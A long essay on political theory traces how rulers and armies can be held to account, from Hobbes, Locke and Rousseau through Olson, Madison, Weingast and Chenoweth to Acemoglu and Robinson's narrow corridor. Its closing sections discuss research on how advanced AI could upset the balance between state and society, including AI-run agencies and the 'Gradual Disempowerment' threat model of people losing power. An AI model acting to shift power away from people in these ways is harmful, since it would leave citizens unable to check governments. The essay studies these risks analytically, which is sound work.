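Locke's argument about safety is stronger. He says in §137 that a man exposed to the arbitrary power of one commander of 100,000 men is much worse off than a man exposed to 100,000 separate men. Separate attackers come alone or in small gangs, and a farmer can fight them, hide or call his neighbours. He can do very little against the commander, because by submitting he has disarmed himself and armed the commander. Locke thought it foolish to guard against polecats and foxes but feel safe in being eaten by lions (§93).

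Hobbes could answer that this comparison considers how much harm each could do but not how likely each is to do it. Suppose a farmer has a one in fifty chance of a violent death each year without a government, and a one in a thousand chance under an ordinary absolute ruler. He is twenty times safer under the ruler, even though he could never survive the ruler's hostility. Under a ruler like Stalin the odds might be reversed, and the farmer cannot know who will rule next. But Locke only had to show that people could have a government safer than either, because he was not recommending life among 100,000 separate men.

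Calling power a trust also helps Locke answer Hobbes's objection that a ruler cannot make a contract with a people that does not yet exist. In English law, a trustee holds property for another's benefit, and a court can remove him if he misuses it. In Locke's account, individuals first agree to form a society that will act by majority, and that society then entrusts power to a government. The ruler need not have promised the people anything, and their society survives if they remove him.

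Events in England the winter before Locke's book appeared give this some support. James II fled to France in December 1688, leaving the country with no king and no sitting parliament. An assembly that no king had summoned met in January, declared the throne vacant, and in February offered it to William of Orange and his wife Mary. Hobbes held that a people without a sovereign is only a crowd, but the English held together well enough to choose a new ruler. A Hobbesian would point out that William already had an army in London, and that the change of king led to war in Scotland and Ireland.

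Locke named no court that could hear a complaint against the ruler. He says that if a ruler rejects the people's judgment, they can only "appeal to heaven" (§§241–242). In practice this means fighting, and each man must judge for himself whether to do it. Hobbes would object that this brings back private judgment and would likely lead to civil war.

Locke answers that people are slow to rebel. They are used to their governments and put up with many mistakes and bad laws. They rise only when "a long train of abuses" shows them what the ruler intends (§225). He compares them to passengers whose captain may turn aside for bad winds or leaks but always steers back towards Algiers, where he means to sell them as slaves (§210). A few injured men cannot overturn a government unless most people feel threatened (§208). Locke adds that badly treated people will revolt whatever anyone has taught them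 about kings (§224), so a doctrine of obedience would not keep the peace either.

Locke's prediction that people rebel only after a long train of abuses has sometimes failed. In the winter of 1860–61, seven American states left the Union after losing a presidential election and before the winner took office. South Carolina justified this by citing the Declaration of Independence on the right of a people to abolish its government. The new president had not yet had the chance to abuse these states, but enough of their leaders expected him to. The people they held in slavery had endured far worse for generations, and the seceding states did not count them among the people entitled to judge.

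The patience that Locke relies on can also protect a tyrant. A ruler who takes a little more power each year may control the army and the courts before the people agree on what he intends. A persecuted minority has even less hope, because most people do not feel its injuries. It is also hard to know who speaks for the people. Hobbes wrote that an army is so large that a popular general can easily persuade his soldiers that they are the people, and he thought Julius Caesar took power this way.

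### Rousseau: a sovereign people and a removable government

Rousseau gave the people a regular way to judge their government. *The Social Contract* (1762) is the best-known statement of popular sovereignty, the view that final authority stays with the people and the government is their agent. It also keeps much more of Hobbes than Locke's theory does.

In Rousseau's social contract, each person gives himself and all his rights to the whole community. Rousseau allows no exceptions, for a reason Hobbes would have recognised. If individuals kept some rights against the public, there would be nobody above both to settle their disputes, and each man would soon claim to be his own judge in everything. The citizens acting together are the sovereign. They cannot divide their authority or give it away, and no law binds them as a body, not even the social contract. Rousseau thought this would give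 nobody a master, because everyone gives up the same rights and gains the same rights over the others.

For Rousseau, the government, whether a king or a council, only carries out the laws. Its members hold a commission from the people, who can change its terms or take it back. Rousseau put every government in the position Hobbes had given a king elected for life. As Gutnick Allen notes, Hobbes had also written in *De Cive* that the people rules in every government, by which he meant that a monarch's will counts as the people's. Rousseau instead required the people to meet and vote.

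Rousseau wanted assemblies on fixed dates that the government had no right to cancel. Each would open with two separate votes, one on whether to keep the present form of government and one on whether to leave it in the hands of those running it. The government would have no authority while the people met. Citizens could then dismiss a ruler without guessing whether everyone else also wanted the ruler gone, as they must in Locke's account.

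But the plan suits a town whose citizens can meet in one place. Rousseau rejected representation, and wrote that the English were free only while electing members of Parliament. The government would also control the soldiers between assemblies. He expected every government to work against the sovereign people and try to prevent their meetings, and he thought sooner or later one would succeed. He said the citizens would then owe it no obedience, though it might force them to obey.

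A condemned man is worse off under Rousseau's theory than under Hobbes's. Hobbes allowed him to fight the guards, but Rousseau held that a citizen ought to die when the government tells him that the state needs his death, because he has lived in safety on that condition.

Rousseau sought to protect individuals by having the sovereign act only through general laws, which come from all the citizens and apply to all of them. Such laws should express what he called the general will, which aims at the common interest and can differ from the sum of what people want for themselves. A majority would then have no reason to make a law oppressive, because its own members would have to live under it. This reasoning holds for a tax that everyone pays, but not for a ban on a form of worship that only a tenth of the citizens practise, since the ban names nobody yet burdens only that tenth. Rousseau himself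 would have let the state banish anyone who rejected the short public creed that he thought every citizen should hold. He also said that a citizen who loses a vote has been mistaken about the general will, which leaves an outvoted minority few grounds for complaint.

The Swiss-French writer Benjamin Constant saw the danger in this after the French Revolution. In *Principles of Politics* (1815), he agreed that all rightful power comes from the people but argued that this power has limits. He wrote that a citizen who gives himself to everybody in fact gives himself to the few who act in everybody's name, because a whole people cannot command an army or run a police force. In the summer of 1793, French voters approved a new constitution. By October, their elected Convention had suspended it until the end of the war, and over the following months revolutionary courts sent thousands to their deaths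 in the name of the people.

Rousseau did not think deputies could exercise the people's sovereignty, so his defenders can fairly say that he would have disowned the Convention. But Constant's objection still holds, because in every large state some people act in the name of the rest, and the more authority a theory gives the people, the more those who act for them can do. Constant thought that Hobbes had arrived at absolute monarchy in the same way, since anyone who grants that the people's authority is absolute can hardly object when one man exercises it for them.

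Constant's remedy was to put part of each person's life, including religion, opinions and property, beyond the reach of any authority. He wrote that if all the other citizens of a nation oppressed just one, their act would still be illegitimate. Hobbes would ask who would enforce such a limit, and whether that enforcer is not the real sovereign. Constant relied on public opinion and on dividing power among several offices. Public opinion does little to protect people the majority dislikes, so their safety depends mainly on whether the officials in those offices will check one another.

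## How those who command force can be held to account

Constant's remedy works only if officials have some reason to check one another. Hobbes thought that subjects' main protection on earth was the ruler's interest in their strength. Later writers have added rival offices, elections and the threat of collective disobedience. All these protections depend on particular people acting at the right moment, and fail when those people are frightened, divided or no longer needed.

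### A ruler who lives on taxes

Olson (1993), in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development*, worked out how far a ruler's interest in his subjects' wealth protects them. He began with China in the 1920s, where the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed the people in his territory heavily, yet most of them apparently preferred him to the roving bandits his army suppressed. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because whatever he leaves will go to the next gang. A bandit who settles down and keeps other thieves out can collect every year, so he gains by leaving people a reason to work. He also gains by paying for order and other public goods, as long as each dollar he spends brings in at least a dollar in extra taxes.

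Suppose a country produces 100 when nobody pays tax, and people work less as the tax rate *t* rises, so that output is 100(1 − *t*). The ruler collects 100*t*(1 − *t*), which is highest when *t* is 50%. Output is then 50, split equally between him and his subjects. If he raised the rate to 60%, output would fall to 40 and he would collect 24 instead of 25.

A ruling group that also earns money in the market does best with a lower tax rate than the autocrat's. If its members earn 40% of market income, they receive the tax plus 40% of what is left after tax, or 100(1 − *t*)(0.4 + 0.6*t*). This total peaks at about 42, when *t* is one sixth, or about 17%. At the autocrat's 50%, the group would receive only 35, and everybody else would keep 15 instead of about 42. In this example, a group that earned half of market income or more would take nothing for itself. McGuire and Olson (1996), in *The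 Economics of Autocracy and Majority Rule*, proved more generally that a majority with a large enough share of market income redistributes nothing to itself.

Olson assumed that democratic politicians were as selfish as the autocrat, so he did not attribute the difference between them to kindness. But he warned that narrow interests can gain control of a democracy. A lobby whose members earn 1% of national income bears only 1% of the damage it does, so it has a reason to keep taking until each extra dollar it gains costs the country a hundred.

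Olson compared the settled bandit to a rancher who protects and waters his cattle. How well such a ruler treats his subjects depends on how long he expects to rule. Suppose a mill is worth 100 and brings him 5 a year in tax. Leaving interest aside, he gains by seizing it unless he expects to last another twenty years. He would like the owner to believe he won't seize the mill, but no judge in the country can hold him to a promise, so people build fewer mills even under a ruler who means well. Olson found no long, unbroken line of absolute rulers who had always respected property and contracts.

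A ruler's self-interest also protects only the people whose work he needs. A king who lives on oil revenue loses little if his subjects are too poor to pay tax. A ruler who keeps his subjects productive so that he can tax them may still spend the money on conquest, which Olson counted among the worst harms of autocracy.

### Offices that check one another

Olson did not expect subjects to overthrow an autocrat just because they would be better off without him. In a country of a million people, a rebel bears the whole risk of rebelling and gets about a millionth of the benefit. Olson thought limits on rulers usually began by accident, when several groups had force and none could defeat the rest. His main example was England in 1689. After decades of conflict, no faction could be sure of ruling the others, so each preferred independent courts and a Parliament that included them all to the risk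 that somebody else would become an autocrat. Hobbes saw divided force as a cause of war, but Olson thought it could also produce a settlement, provided the groups lived mixed together. Groups with separate regions might set up several small autocracies instead.

The settlement of 1689 divided control of the army, over which King and Parliament had gone to war in 1642. The king still commanded it, but the Bill of Rights made it illegal to keep a standing army in peacetime without Parliament's consent. Parliament also gave army courts only temporary power to punish mutiny and desertion, which it renewed almost every year. A king who stopped summoning Parliament would soon have had no lawful way to pay his soldiers or to punish deserters. Douglass North and Barry Weingast, in a passage that PolicyEd reproduces, write that concern for their reputation very seldom made rulers keep such bargains,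 because sooner or later they needed money badly enough to break them.

Montesquieu took England as his model in *The Spirit of the Laws* (1748). He argued that men who both make and carry out the laws can pass tyrannical laws and enforce them tyrannically, and that nobody is safe if they are also the judges. He wanted the executive to command the army, and the legislature to vote its money each year and have the right to disband it. Hobbes had objected that a government of three bodies would be unable to act when it most needed to. Montesquieu accepted that the three powers might deadlock, but he thought events would force them to act, and so to act together.

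In *Federalist* No. 51 (1788), a newspaper essay defending the proposed American constitution, James Madison explained why officials would defend their own branch of government. He wrote that a government must first be able to control the governed and then be obliged to control itself. He saw elections as the main way to oblige it, but as a further precaution, "ambition must be made to counteract ambition". A senator's importance depends on the Senate's, so he has a selfish reason to resist a president who tries to bypass it. The Constitution also gives him the means to resist, since the Senate can reject a president's appointments and remove a president whom the House has impeached.

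Madison's mechanism fails when officials care more about their party than about their branch. The legal scholars Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006) that this is normal in American government, and that Congress checks a president mainly when the opposing party controls it. Legislators whose careers depend on the president's popularity have little to gain by defending Congress's powers against him.

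Control of the army's money can also be weaker than it looks. The American Constitution forbids Congress to fund the army for more than two years at a time. When the parties in Congress could not agree on a budget in October 2025, much of the government closed for 43 days, and the administration paid soldiers with money that Congress had meant for military research. Nobody took up arms over the deadlock, which counts against Hobbes's prediction, although the executive kept its army paid without a new vote.

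### Elections

Voters can restrain a government without holding office themselves. The economist Robert Barro's *The Control of Politicians* (1973) and the political scientist John Ferejohn's *Incumbent Performance and Electoral Control* (1986) model how elections make this possible. Voters cannot see everything an incumbent does and have no reason to believe candidates' promises, but they can decide to re-elect him only if the results are good enough. He then behaves if keeping office is worth more to him than what he could take for himself now.

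Suppose each term is worth 10 to a president, and a president who behaves has an 80% chance of winning each election. His future terms are worth 10 × 0.8 plus 10 × 0.8² and so on, which comes to 40. He will refuse a bribe of 25 if taking it is certain to end his career. If well-behaved presidents have only a 60% chance, his future terms are worth 15, and he takes the bribe. Voters who often remove well-behaved presidents over bad harvests therefore give later presidents more reason to take bribes.

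The model also predicts that a politician will behave worse in his last permitted term. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan tested this in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption* (2011), using audits of Brazilian towns whose mayors could serve only two terms in a row. Mayors who could run again misappropriated 27% less money than mayors who could not, but they still stole a good deal.

An incumbent can also play voters off against one another. If each region votes only on what it has received, he needs to satisfy just over half of them, and regions that fear being left out will settle for less. Ferejohn concluded that voters keep more control if they judge the government by how the whole country is doing. But the election may then do nothing to protect a minority that the government treats badly.

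Both models assume that a president who loses will leave. In 2010 Laurent Gbagbo, the president of Côte d'Ivoire, lost an election according to the country's electoral commission and the United Nations. He kept control of the palace and much of the army, and about 3,000 people died before his opponent's forces captured him the following April with French and UN help. More often, elected leaders gradually dismantle the checks on their power. The economist Thomas Apolte names Russia, Venezuela, Thailand and Turkey as perhaps the most prominent young democracies to have slid back into autocracy.

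Michael Munger, writing for Econlib, describes elections as contests over which team will run the state's monopoly of force, and says that the threat of replacement limits the harm any team can do. He recognises that somebody has to keep the contest open while one team holds the monopoly. His answer includes blockchains and contracts that computers carry out automatically, but it is hard to see how these would have removed Laurent Gbagbo, who refused to give up the presidency of Côte d'Ivoire after losing the 2010 election.

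### Refusing together

In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law* (1997), Weingast treated the protection of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler needs some of his people's support, and he falls if enough of them oppose him at once.

Suppose a country has two groups, farmers and merchants, and each has 8 when the ruler respects its rights. He can try to seize 3 from either group. A group that opposes him loses 1, whether or not he falls. If both groups oppose him, he falls and gets nothing, but if only one does, he keeps what he took. The table gives the farmers' payoff first and the merchants' second.

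| Who opposes the ruler | He seizes from both groups | He seizes from the merchants only |
|---|---|---|
| Both groups | 7, 7 | 7, 7 |
| Only the farmers | 4, 5 | 7, 5 |
| Only the merchants | 5, 4 | 8, 4 |
| Nobody | 5, 5 | 8, 5 |

If the ruler robs both groups, each does better to oppose him if the other will (7 rather than 5) and to keep quiet if the other won't (5 rather than 4). Farmers who think the merchants will join them with probability *p* can expect 4 + 3*p* from opposing him, so they will oppose him if *p* is above one third.

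A cleverer ruler robs only the merchants. The farmers then have 8 if they stay out and 7 if they oppose him, whatever the merchants do. The merchants can see that the farmers will stay out, so they submit. The ruler could even give the farmers part of what he took to make sure they don't oppose him.

The farmers may still defend the merchants if they expect to be next. Suppose farmers who fail to help once lose the merchants' help for good, and the ruler then seizes 3 from them every year. By opposing him now, they give up 1 this year to avoid losing 3 in every later year. This is worth it if they care about each year at least a quarter as much as the one before. But the ruler can also leave the farmers alone indefinitely, and then they have no reason to defend the merchants. Either arrangement can last once everybody expects it, so repeated dealings make limited government possible without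 making it likely.

A constitution can help the two groups by defining in advance what counts as a violation. Suppose it forbids the ruler to take property without a vote of the assembly. If he takes the merchants' goods without one, the farmers do not have to decide whether the merchants deserved it. They know he has broken the rule, and they know the merchants and the other farmers know it too. *Reclaiming Constitutional Authority of Algorithmic Power* (2025), drawing on Weingast, stresses that a constitution has to define transgressions clearly, because people must recognise one before they can act against it together.

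Hadfield and Weingast (2014), in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law*, extend the idea to law in general. They think ordinary people can enforce law, even without a central authority, by refusing to cooperate with those who break it. For this to work, some institution has to state publicly what deserves punishment, and its rules need to be clear, stable, open and universal.

Weingast's game offers the best answer to Hobbes's regress, in which any judge who can punish the ruler either is the real sovereign or needs another judge above him. In the game, the ruler's own subjects punish him. Neither the farmers nor the merchants can command him or remove him alone, so neither group is sovereign. Each group does its part because the other would otherwise desert it later. Each therefore helps to enforce the rule on the other, and the regress ends without a highest enforcer. *Sovereignty as Exchange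 of Political Property Rights*, an article in *Public Choice*, goes further and defines a sovereign as a party to a political bargain that no third party enforces.

Hobbes would reply that somebody must still judge whether the ruler has broken the rule. Citizens do need a common judgment, but they can have one without a judge who commands them. Most of them have to reach the same conclusion and expect the others to reach it too. A court can help by announcing that the ruler has broken the law, even if it has no soldiers. Vague rules help much less, as the militiamen of Leicestershire found in 1642.

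A well-known law may also help the officials who have to carry out a ruler's orders. Dragu and Polborn (2013) argue that human rights laws can shape what administrators expect of one another when a government asks them to violate somebody's rights. A prison guard is more likely to refuse an order to torture a prisoner if he thinks his colleagues will refuse too, and a law they all know gives him a reason to think so. This protection weakens if the government has already dismissed the guards who took the law seriously.

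Mittal and Weingast (2013) argue in *Self-Enforcing Constitutions* that the American constitution had become self-enforcing by about 1800, except over slavery. Law & Liberty's *The Stability of Constitutions* describes one of Weingast's general conditions for stability, which is that citizens who feel a government threatens their property or well-being will often support action outside the constitution to stop it. A constitution is therefore safer if it prevents the government from threatening what people most fear losing. Slaveholders in the United States most feared losing their property in other human beings, and Weingast (2002), in *Institutions and Political Commitment*, treats protection for that property as necessary to the bargain that held the country together.

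The groups able to enforce the Constitution agreed for some seventy years to protect slavery, and enslaved people had no part in the agreement. Rules that bind a ruler can be very unjust to anyone too weak to help enforce them. Powerful people may also be better at coordinating than everyone else. *Elite Collective Agency and the State* (Ertürk, 2019) describes how elites try to stop the state from abusing its power while relying on it to discipline defectors in their own ranks. An elite that manages this is itself safe and may have little reason to protect anyone else.

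Few countries keep such agreements for long. *Democratization and Countermajoritarian Institutions* (Alberts, Warshaw and Weingast, 2012) puts the half-life of democratic constitutions adopted between 1789 and 2005 at sixteen years.

### How many people a ruler needs

Late in life, Hobbes came close to explaining why coordinated refusal works in *Behemoth*, his history of the Civil War in dialogue. One speaker says that an army can force people to obey the law, and then asks, "But what shall force the army?" Hobbes concluded that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". He still wanted the people to obey rather than set terms, and he wanted the universities to teach obedience because preachers and gentlemen had learned their dangerous opinions there.

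David Hume made the same observation in his essay *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He argued that because the governed always have more force than their governors, even the most military governments have only opinion to support them. But he noticed that the opinion of very few people may be enough. A sultan of Egypt might drive his harmless subjects like animals, as long as he led his Mamluks, the soldiers who guarded him, by their opinion. In the model in *Guarding the Guardians*, members of the ruling group can join a rebellion, and this threat affects how the rulers share power even when no one rebels. The Mamluks could therefore expect a good share, unlike subjects who posed no threat.

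Madison tried to make the group that could resist a standing army as large as possible. In *Federalist* No. 46 he calculated that the United States could support an army of at most 25,000 to 30,000 men. He wrote that it would face a militia of nearly half a million, led by officers they had chosen and state governments they trusted. The militia would have outnumbered the army by at least about seventeen to one, and Madison doubted that the army could ever conquer it.

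Madison's arithmetic would still favour the citizens if only numbers mattered. The American forces have about 1.3 million people on active duty in a population of about 340 million, a smaller share than the 1% he allowed for. But regular soldiers and militiamen carried much the same muskets in 1788, while a civilian with a rifle today has no effective defence against aircraft and armoured vehicles. The president can also take command of a state's National Guard, as Eisenhower did in Arkansas. Citizens now depend much more on soldiers refusing to fight them than on being able to defeat the army.

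Soldiers sometimes refuse orders. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns usually attracted far more people, and they were more likely to succeed when soldiers or police defected. Defection is easier when a nonviolent crowd is large and varied, because an officer may have relatives in it and is less afraid that it will hurt him.

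These figures do not prove that nonviolence causes success. People may choose peaceful methods where a government is already weak, and soldiers may defect because they see that it is about to fall. Alexei Anisin argued in 2020 that the original data left out many failed campaigns and counted some with riots as nonviolent, which made peaceful methods look better than they were. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns has also fallen. Chenoweth reported in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) that fewer than 34% of them had succeeded since 2010, compared with about 8% of violent ones.

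Chenoweth had also observed that no campaign in the original data failed if at least 3.5% of the population took part at its peak, but later named two exceptions, Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011. In Bahrain, well over 3.5% of the population joined the protests. But the monarchy had recruited many of its police and soldiers from abroad, who had no relatives among the protesters, and Saudi Arabia sent troops to help it. A ruler who could use AI systems in place of soldiers and officials would not need even foreign recruits.

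### Armies that obey the right people

If soldiers never refuse an order, a ruler can use them against anyone, but if they refuse whenever they disagree, they become the rulers themselves. The political scientist Peter Feaver described this problem in *The Civil-Military Problematique* (1996). A society creates an army because it fears its enemies, but then it has to fear the army too. It wants the army to be strong enough to do anything civilians ask and obedient enough to do only what they authorize.

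In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver compares civilian leaders to an employer who cannot watch everything his staff do. Officers may delay carrying out orders, leak plans to the press or give advice that makes the option they dislike look impossible. Civilians can monitor them closely or leave them alone, and officers obey if the punishment they expect for shirking outweighs what they would gain from it. Feaver holds that elected civilians have a "right to be wrong", since voters chose them to make the decision and can punish them for it.

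The comparison with an employer helps explain slow compliance and quiet sabotage, but it explains much less about why an army would accept punishment from people who have no guns. A general who plans a coup is deterred by the chance that other officers will not follow him, rather than by the prospect of the president dismissing him afterwards. Civilian control therefore depends on the same kind of shared expectation as a constitution does.

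Egypt shows why it matters which orders soldiers refuse. In February 2011 the army declined to save President Hosni Mubarak from enormous protests, and he resigned. In July 2013, again after enormous protests, the same army removed Mohamed Morsi, whom Egyptians had elected a year earlier. The next month security forces killed at least 800 people in one day while clearing a protest camp of his supporters. The army could say that it was acting for the people both when it declined to save Mubarak and when it removed Morsi. Many countries try to limit this discretion by requiring soldiers to refuse plainly illegal orders and obey all others. Such a rule can help soldiers coordinate if the law is clear and they know it, but a government that can rewrite the law can change which orders are illegal.

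### Being safe and being left alone

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit offers a way to judge all these devices. In *Republicanism* (1997), he argues that a person is unfree if somebody else has the power to interfere in his choices without being answerable to him, even if that power goes unused. A slave whose kind master lets him do as he likes is still unfree, because he has to keep his master's goodwill. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit suggests that free citizens should be able to look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. When the government decides against them, they should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than to a hostile will. Pettit thinks this requires citizens to share equally in controlling the government, both through elections and through ways to contest its decisions between elections.

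Hobbes had already rejected this idea of freedom. In chapter 21 of *Leviathan* he notes that the republic of Lucca had "Libertas" written on its towers, but says that nobody there had more freedom from serving the state than a man in Constantinople under the sultan. For Hobbes, a man is free as far as nothing stops him from doing what he wants, so a sultan who interferes little can leave his subjects freer than a republic that interferes a lot. The sultan's subjects might agree while he lived, but they would have to plan their lives around his moods and his choice of heir. Hobbes's definition leaves out this burden, which Olson's mill owner would recognise.

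By Pettit's test, Olson's ruler dominates his subjects even if he never takes more than half, because only his own calculation stops him. The farmers and merchants do better if each group can rely on the other. Thomas Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017) challenges this kind of protection, arguing that if the people have enough collective power to restrain their government, they also have enough to crush any minority, so the minority is still at somebody's mercy. Pettit could answer that millions of unorganised people are not yet an agent with power over anyone, but that is little comfort to a minority whose neighbours have organised before. It seems better to treat his test as a matter of degree and ask how many people would have to agree before they could harm someone with impunity.

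### The narrow corridor

Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson combine several of these checks in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019). They picture a country's history as a path on a chart, with state power on one axis and society's power on the other. Where the state is much stronger, as in China, they call it a despotic Leviathan. Where it can hardly govern, as in Somalia, they call the Leviathan absent. Liberty survives in a corridor between these conditions, where state and society are strong enough to check each other and the Leviathan is "shackled". The corridor is narrow because each side has to keep growing to match the other. If a state gains new surveillance powers, for example, society needs courts and newspapers that can find out how the state uses them.

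The theory fits much of what the separate devices suggest. A state too weak to protect people leaves them to local strongmen, and a society too weak to resist its ruler depends on the ruler's good sense. But the theory is hard to test because each axis combines things that do not always change together. State power includes collecting taxes, running schools and commanding soldiers, while society's power includes unions, elections, newspapers and the habit of protest. Without a way to measure these powers independently of the outcome, a historian can place a country outside the corridor simply because it lost its liberty.

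In *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models*, Songhori (2026) points out that the book plots no country's path, and tries to plot the paths of twelve countries. Four language models scored each country from 0 to 10 on both axes, usually a decade at a time. For each period, a model first listed the events and trends that had strengthened or weakened either side, then gave its scores using a fixed scale and its own scores for earlier periods. The exercise cost about 15 dollars.

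Most countries ended up where one would expect from the book. Britain, France, India and the United States finished inside the corridor, and Iran and China finished well on the side of the state. The exception was Zambia, which Songhori had expected to be a state that existed mostly on paper. The models placed it inside the corridor, apparently because power has changed hands peacefully there since 1991.

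The models agreed only moderately about how each country had changed. Their agreement was about 0.7 on both axes, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0.8 is the usual standard for strong agreement, but only 0.16 on India's state. Songhori also compared one model's scores with those from V-Dem, a project that combines the judgments of many country experts. The two sets of scores often moved together on society's power, but for most countries their changes in the state's power from one period to the next were almost unrelated. This is partly because the V-Dem measure he used records control of territory, which is already close to its maximum in most established states.

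A larger problem is that the models were almost certainly trained on V-Dem and a good deal of writing about the book. The scoring instructions also name Acemoglu and Robinson. In the one example Songhori prints in full, for Britain in the 1830s, the model's list of events ends with a note that Acemoglu and Robinson use this period as a case of a country inside the corridor. Agreement of this kind cannot confirm the theory, since a model may be repeating the book's conclusions. Songhori presents the scores as a cheap first draft for experts to correct, which seems about right.

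Better scores would still not measure whether soldiers would obey an order to act against their own country's people, which matters a great deal to Hobbes's question. A country can have strong unions, busy newspapers and crowded elections, but its ruler can still turn the army on them if the soldiers obey, and the soldiers may not know whether they would until he gives the order.

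## What advanced AI could do to the balance between state and society

A ruler with an army of machines could test beforehand whether it would fire on a crowd, and might need far fewer officials to watch his subjects and collect taxes. Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) ask in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies* how such changes would affect countries in the narrow corridor, where state and society can still check each other. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system at least as good as the top tenth of skilled adults across a wide range of mental work.

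They think AGI could push a free society out of the corridor on either side. A government that used it effectively could watch everyone and punish every breach of the law, which would make it a despotic Leviathan. If companies, criminals and private groups adopted it faster than the government did, the state might be unable to police or regulate them, and the Leviathan would be absent. Electronic payment has already both helped and hindered governments. It let them see much more of the economy than they could when people used cash, but cryptocurrencies then gave money launderers a new way to hide. A country could also suffer both failures at once if its government read every citizen's messages but could not refuse any demand from the company that supplied the software.

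### Glasses that see through walls

Samuel Hammond had already described how one danger could lead to the other in *AI and Leviathan* (2023), a pair of essays from the Foundation for American Innovation. He imagines that everyone can suddenly buy cheap glasses that see through walls and clothes. People could stop minding being seen, line their walls with lead, or set up an authority to inspect everybody's glasses. They could not just agree not to use the glasses because, as Hammond points out, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. He thinks AI will put people in a similar position by making it cheap to extract private information from cameras, microphones and even wifi signals.

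In the second *AI and Leviathan* essay, Hammond treats Hobbes's case for the sovereign as an argument about negative externalities, the costs that one person's actions impose on others. The more harm individuals can do to one another, the more likely they are to end up with civil conflict or a harsh enforcer. He expects liberal governments to weaken first, partly because constitutions restrain them more than they restrain companies. An American court cannot force a defendant to incriminate himself, but an employer with a hidden camera and a reliable AI lie detector could question his staff without their knowing it. Hammond thinks governments will be tempted to clamp down once they see AI as a threat to their sovereignty.

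Some of Hammond's own evidence suggests that AI could strengthen governments. He cites a study of the United States between 1817 and 1905 by the economists Nicola Mastrorocco and Edoardo Teso, which found that the federal bureaucracy grew as railways and telegraphs let politicians monitor distant officials. AI also makes monitoring cheaper. His better evidence is about how governments respond to fear. After 19 hijackers killed nearly 3,000 people in September 2001, the United States introduced security checks and surveillance powers that outlasted the fear of terrorism.

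*The Shattered Leviathan*, a reply to Bullock and colleagues, adds a third danger, from people who want to destroy the state. Its main example is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with more than 10,000 members and over a billion dollars, which killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995. Hobbes's sovereign governs through fear of punishment, which does not deter someone who is ready to die, so the state would have to stop them in advance. According to the essay, that could mean reading what people ask AI systems, censoring the answers and vetting the beliefs of anyone who helps oversee the systems. The essay concedes that these measures would move a country towards despotism.

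This is probably not a separate way out of the corridor, since a state that such people had destroyed would be absent. Aum is also a less clear example than it looks. The sect ran candidates for parliament in 1990 and attacked the subway when it expected a police raid, so it did care about power and its own survival. But the essay is right that a few people with very destructive tools could frighten a majority into accepting surveillance it would otherwise refuse.

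### Officials, agencies and voters

Bullock and colleagues examine how AI affects the decisions of individual officials, the structure of agencies and the ways citizens instruct their government. Their example of officials' decisions comes from the American tax authority, which audits many people who claim a tax credit for low-paid workers, partly because simple returns suit its software. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could take account of a claimant's circumstances, and could also read the complicated returns of the rich. But citizens can identify an official who decides badly, and his superiors can dismiss him, whereas nobody can punish an AI system in that way. Agencies that all use the same model may also all make the same mistake.

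Officials also soften the law by not always enforcing it. American drivers often roll slowly past a stop sign at an empty junction, and the police usually let them. When Tesla's self-driving software did the same, the federal road safety agency had the company recall it in 2022. Hobbes thought most of a subject's liberty lay in matters the law does not cover, but in practice people also have a good deal of liberty because some laws are not enforced. A government that could hold everyone to every rule would remove that liberty without passing any new laws.

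The structure of agencies may change even more than their decisions. Scholars of public administration call an agency "system-level" when software makes its routine decisions and hardly any of its staff deal with the public. Speeding fines can already work this way. A camera reads the number plate, a computer finds the owner, and the fine arrives by post. Bullock and colleagues expect AGI to extend this to work that now requires judgment, until one system might run a whole agency by making copies of itself. Such an agency would have few people left who could question an order, delay it or tell a newspaper about it. Bullock and colleagues warn that unless the agency's designers deliberately spread control, very few people will end up making the decisions.

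Bullock and colleagues consider giving each citizen a "digital twin", an AI system that has learned a person's preferences well enough to comment on laws or even vote for him. Hardly anyone has time to follow every policy that affects him, so governments could learn much more from twins about what people want. Bullock and colleagues think it reasonable to let a twin that is right in 99% of cases stand in when its owner lacks the time or knowledge. But a 1% error rate could reverse a vote of 50.4% to 49.6% if every error favoured the losing side. Twins also cannot go on strike or gather in a public square, which people have often had to do before a government listened to them.

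To keep societies in the corridor, Bullock and colleagues recommend technology that protects privacy, research that makes AI decisions easier to inspect, and agencies where people keep the final judgment. They also want AI tools that let large numbers of citizens deliberate, and they want governments to test new arrangements on a small scale before they need them.

Most of these remedies depend on the government they are meant to restrain. A rule that a person must review every decision works only if a court or legislature can make the agency follow it. Even then, a reviewer with 500 files in an eight-hour day has less than a minute per file and will probably sign whatever the system recommends. Encryption gives citizens more independence because they can use it without anybody's permission. But Bullock and colleagues would allow the authorities to break through privacy protections in defined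 circumstances, and someone outside the government would need the power to stop them from expanding those circumstances.

### A ruler who needs fewer people

Hobbes argued that a ruler gains little by hurting his subjects, because his own strength depends on theirs. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that AI could remove this protection even if nobody plans to seize power:

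1. Governments serve people partly because people vote and complain, and partly because governments need them as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers.
2. AI systems will become able to do most of this work better or more cheaply.
3. Competition will push companies and governments to use them, and those that hold back will lose ground.
4. A government that taxes AI profits and polices its territory with machines has less reason to keep people educated, healthy or content.
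5. People will find it hard to reverse the change, because strikes, protests and revolts worked only while the government needed their cooperation.

Kulveit and colleagues add that if AI comes to draft and interpret laws, the law could become too complicated for people to use without AI. They say that nobody yet has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing all this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

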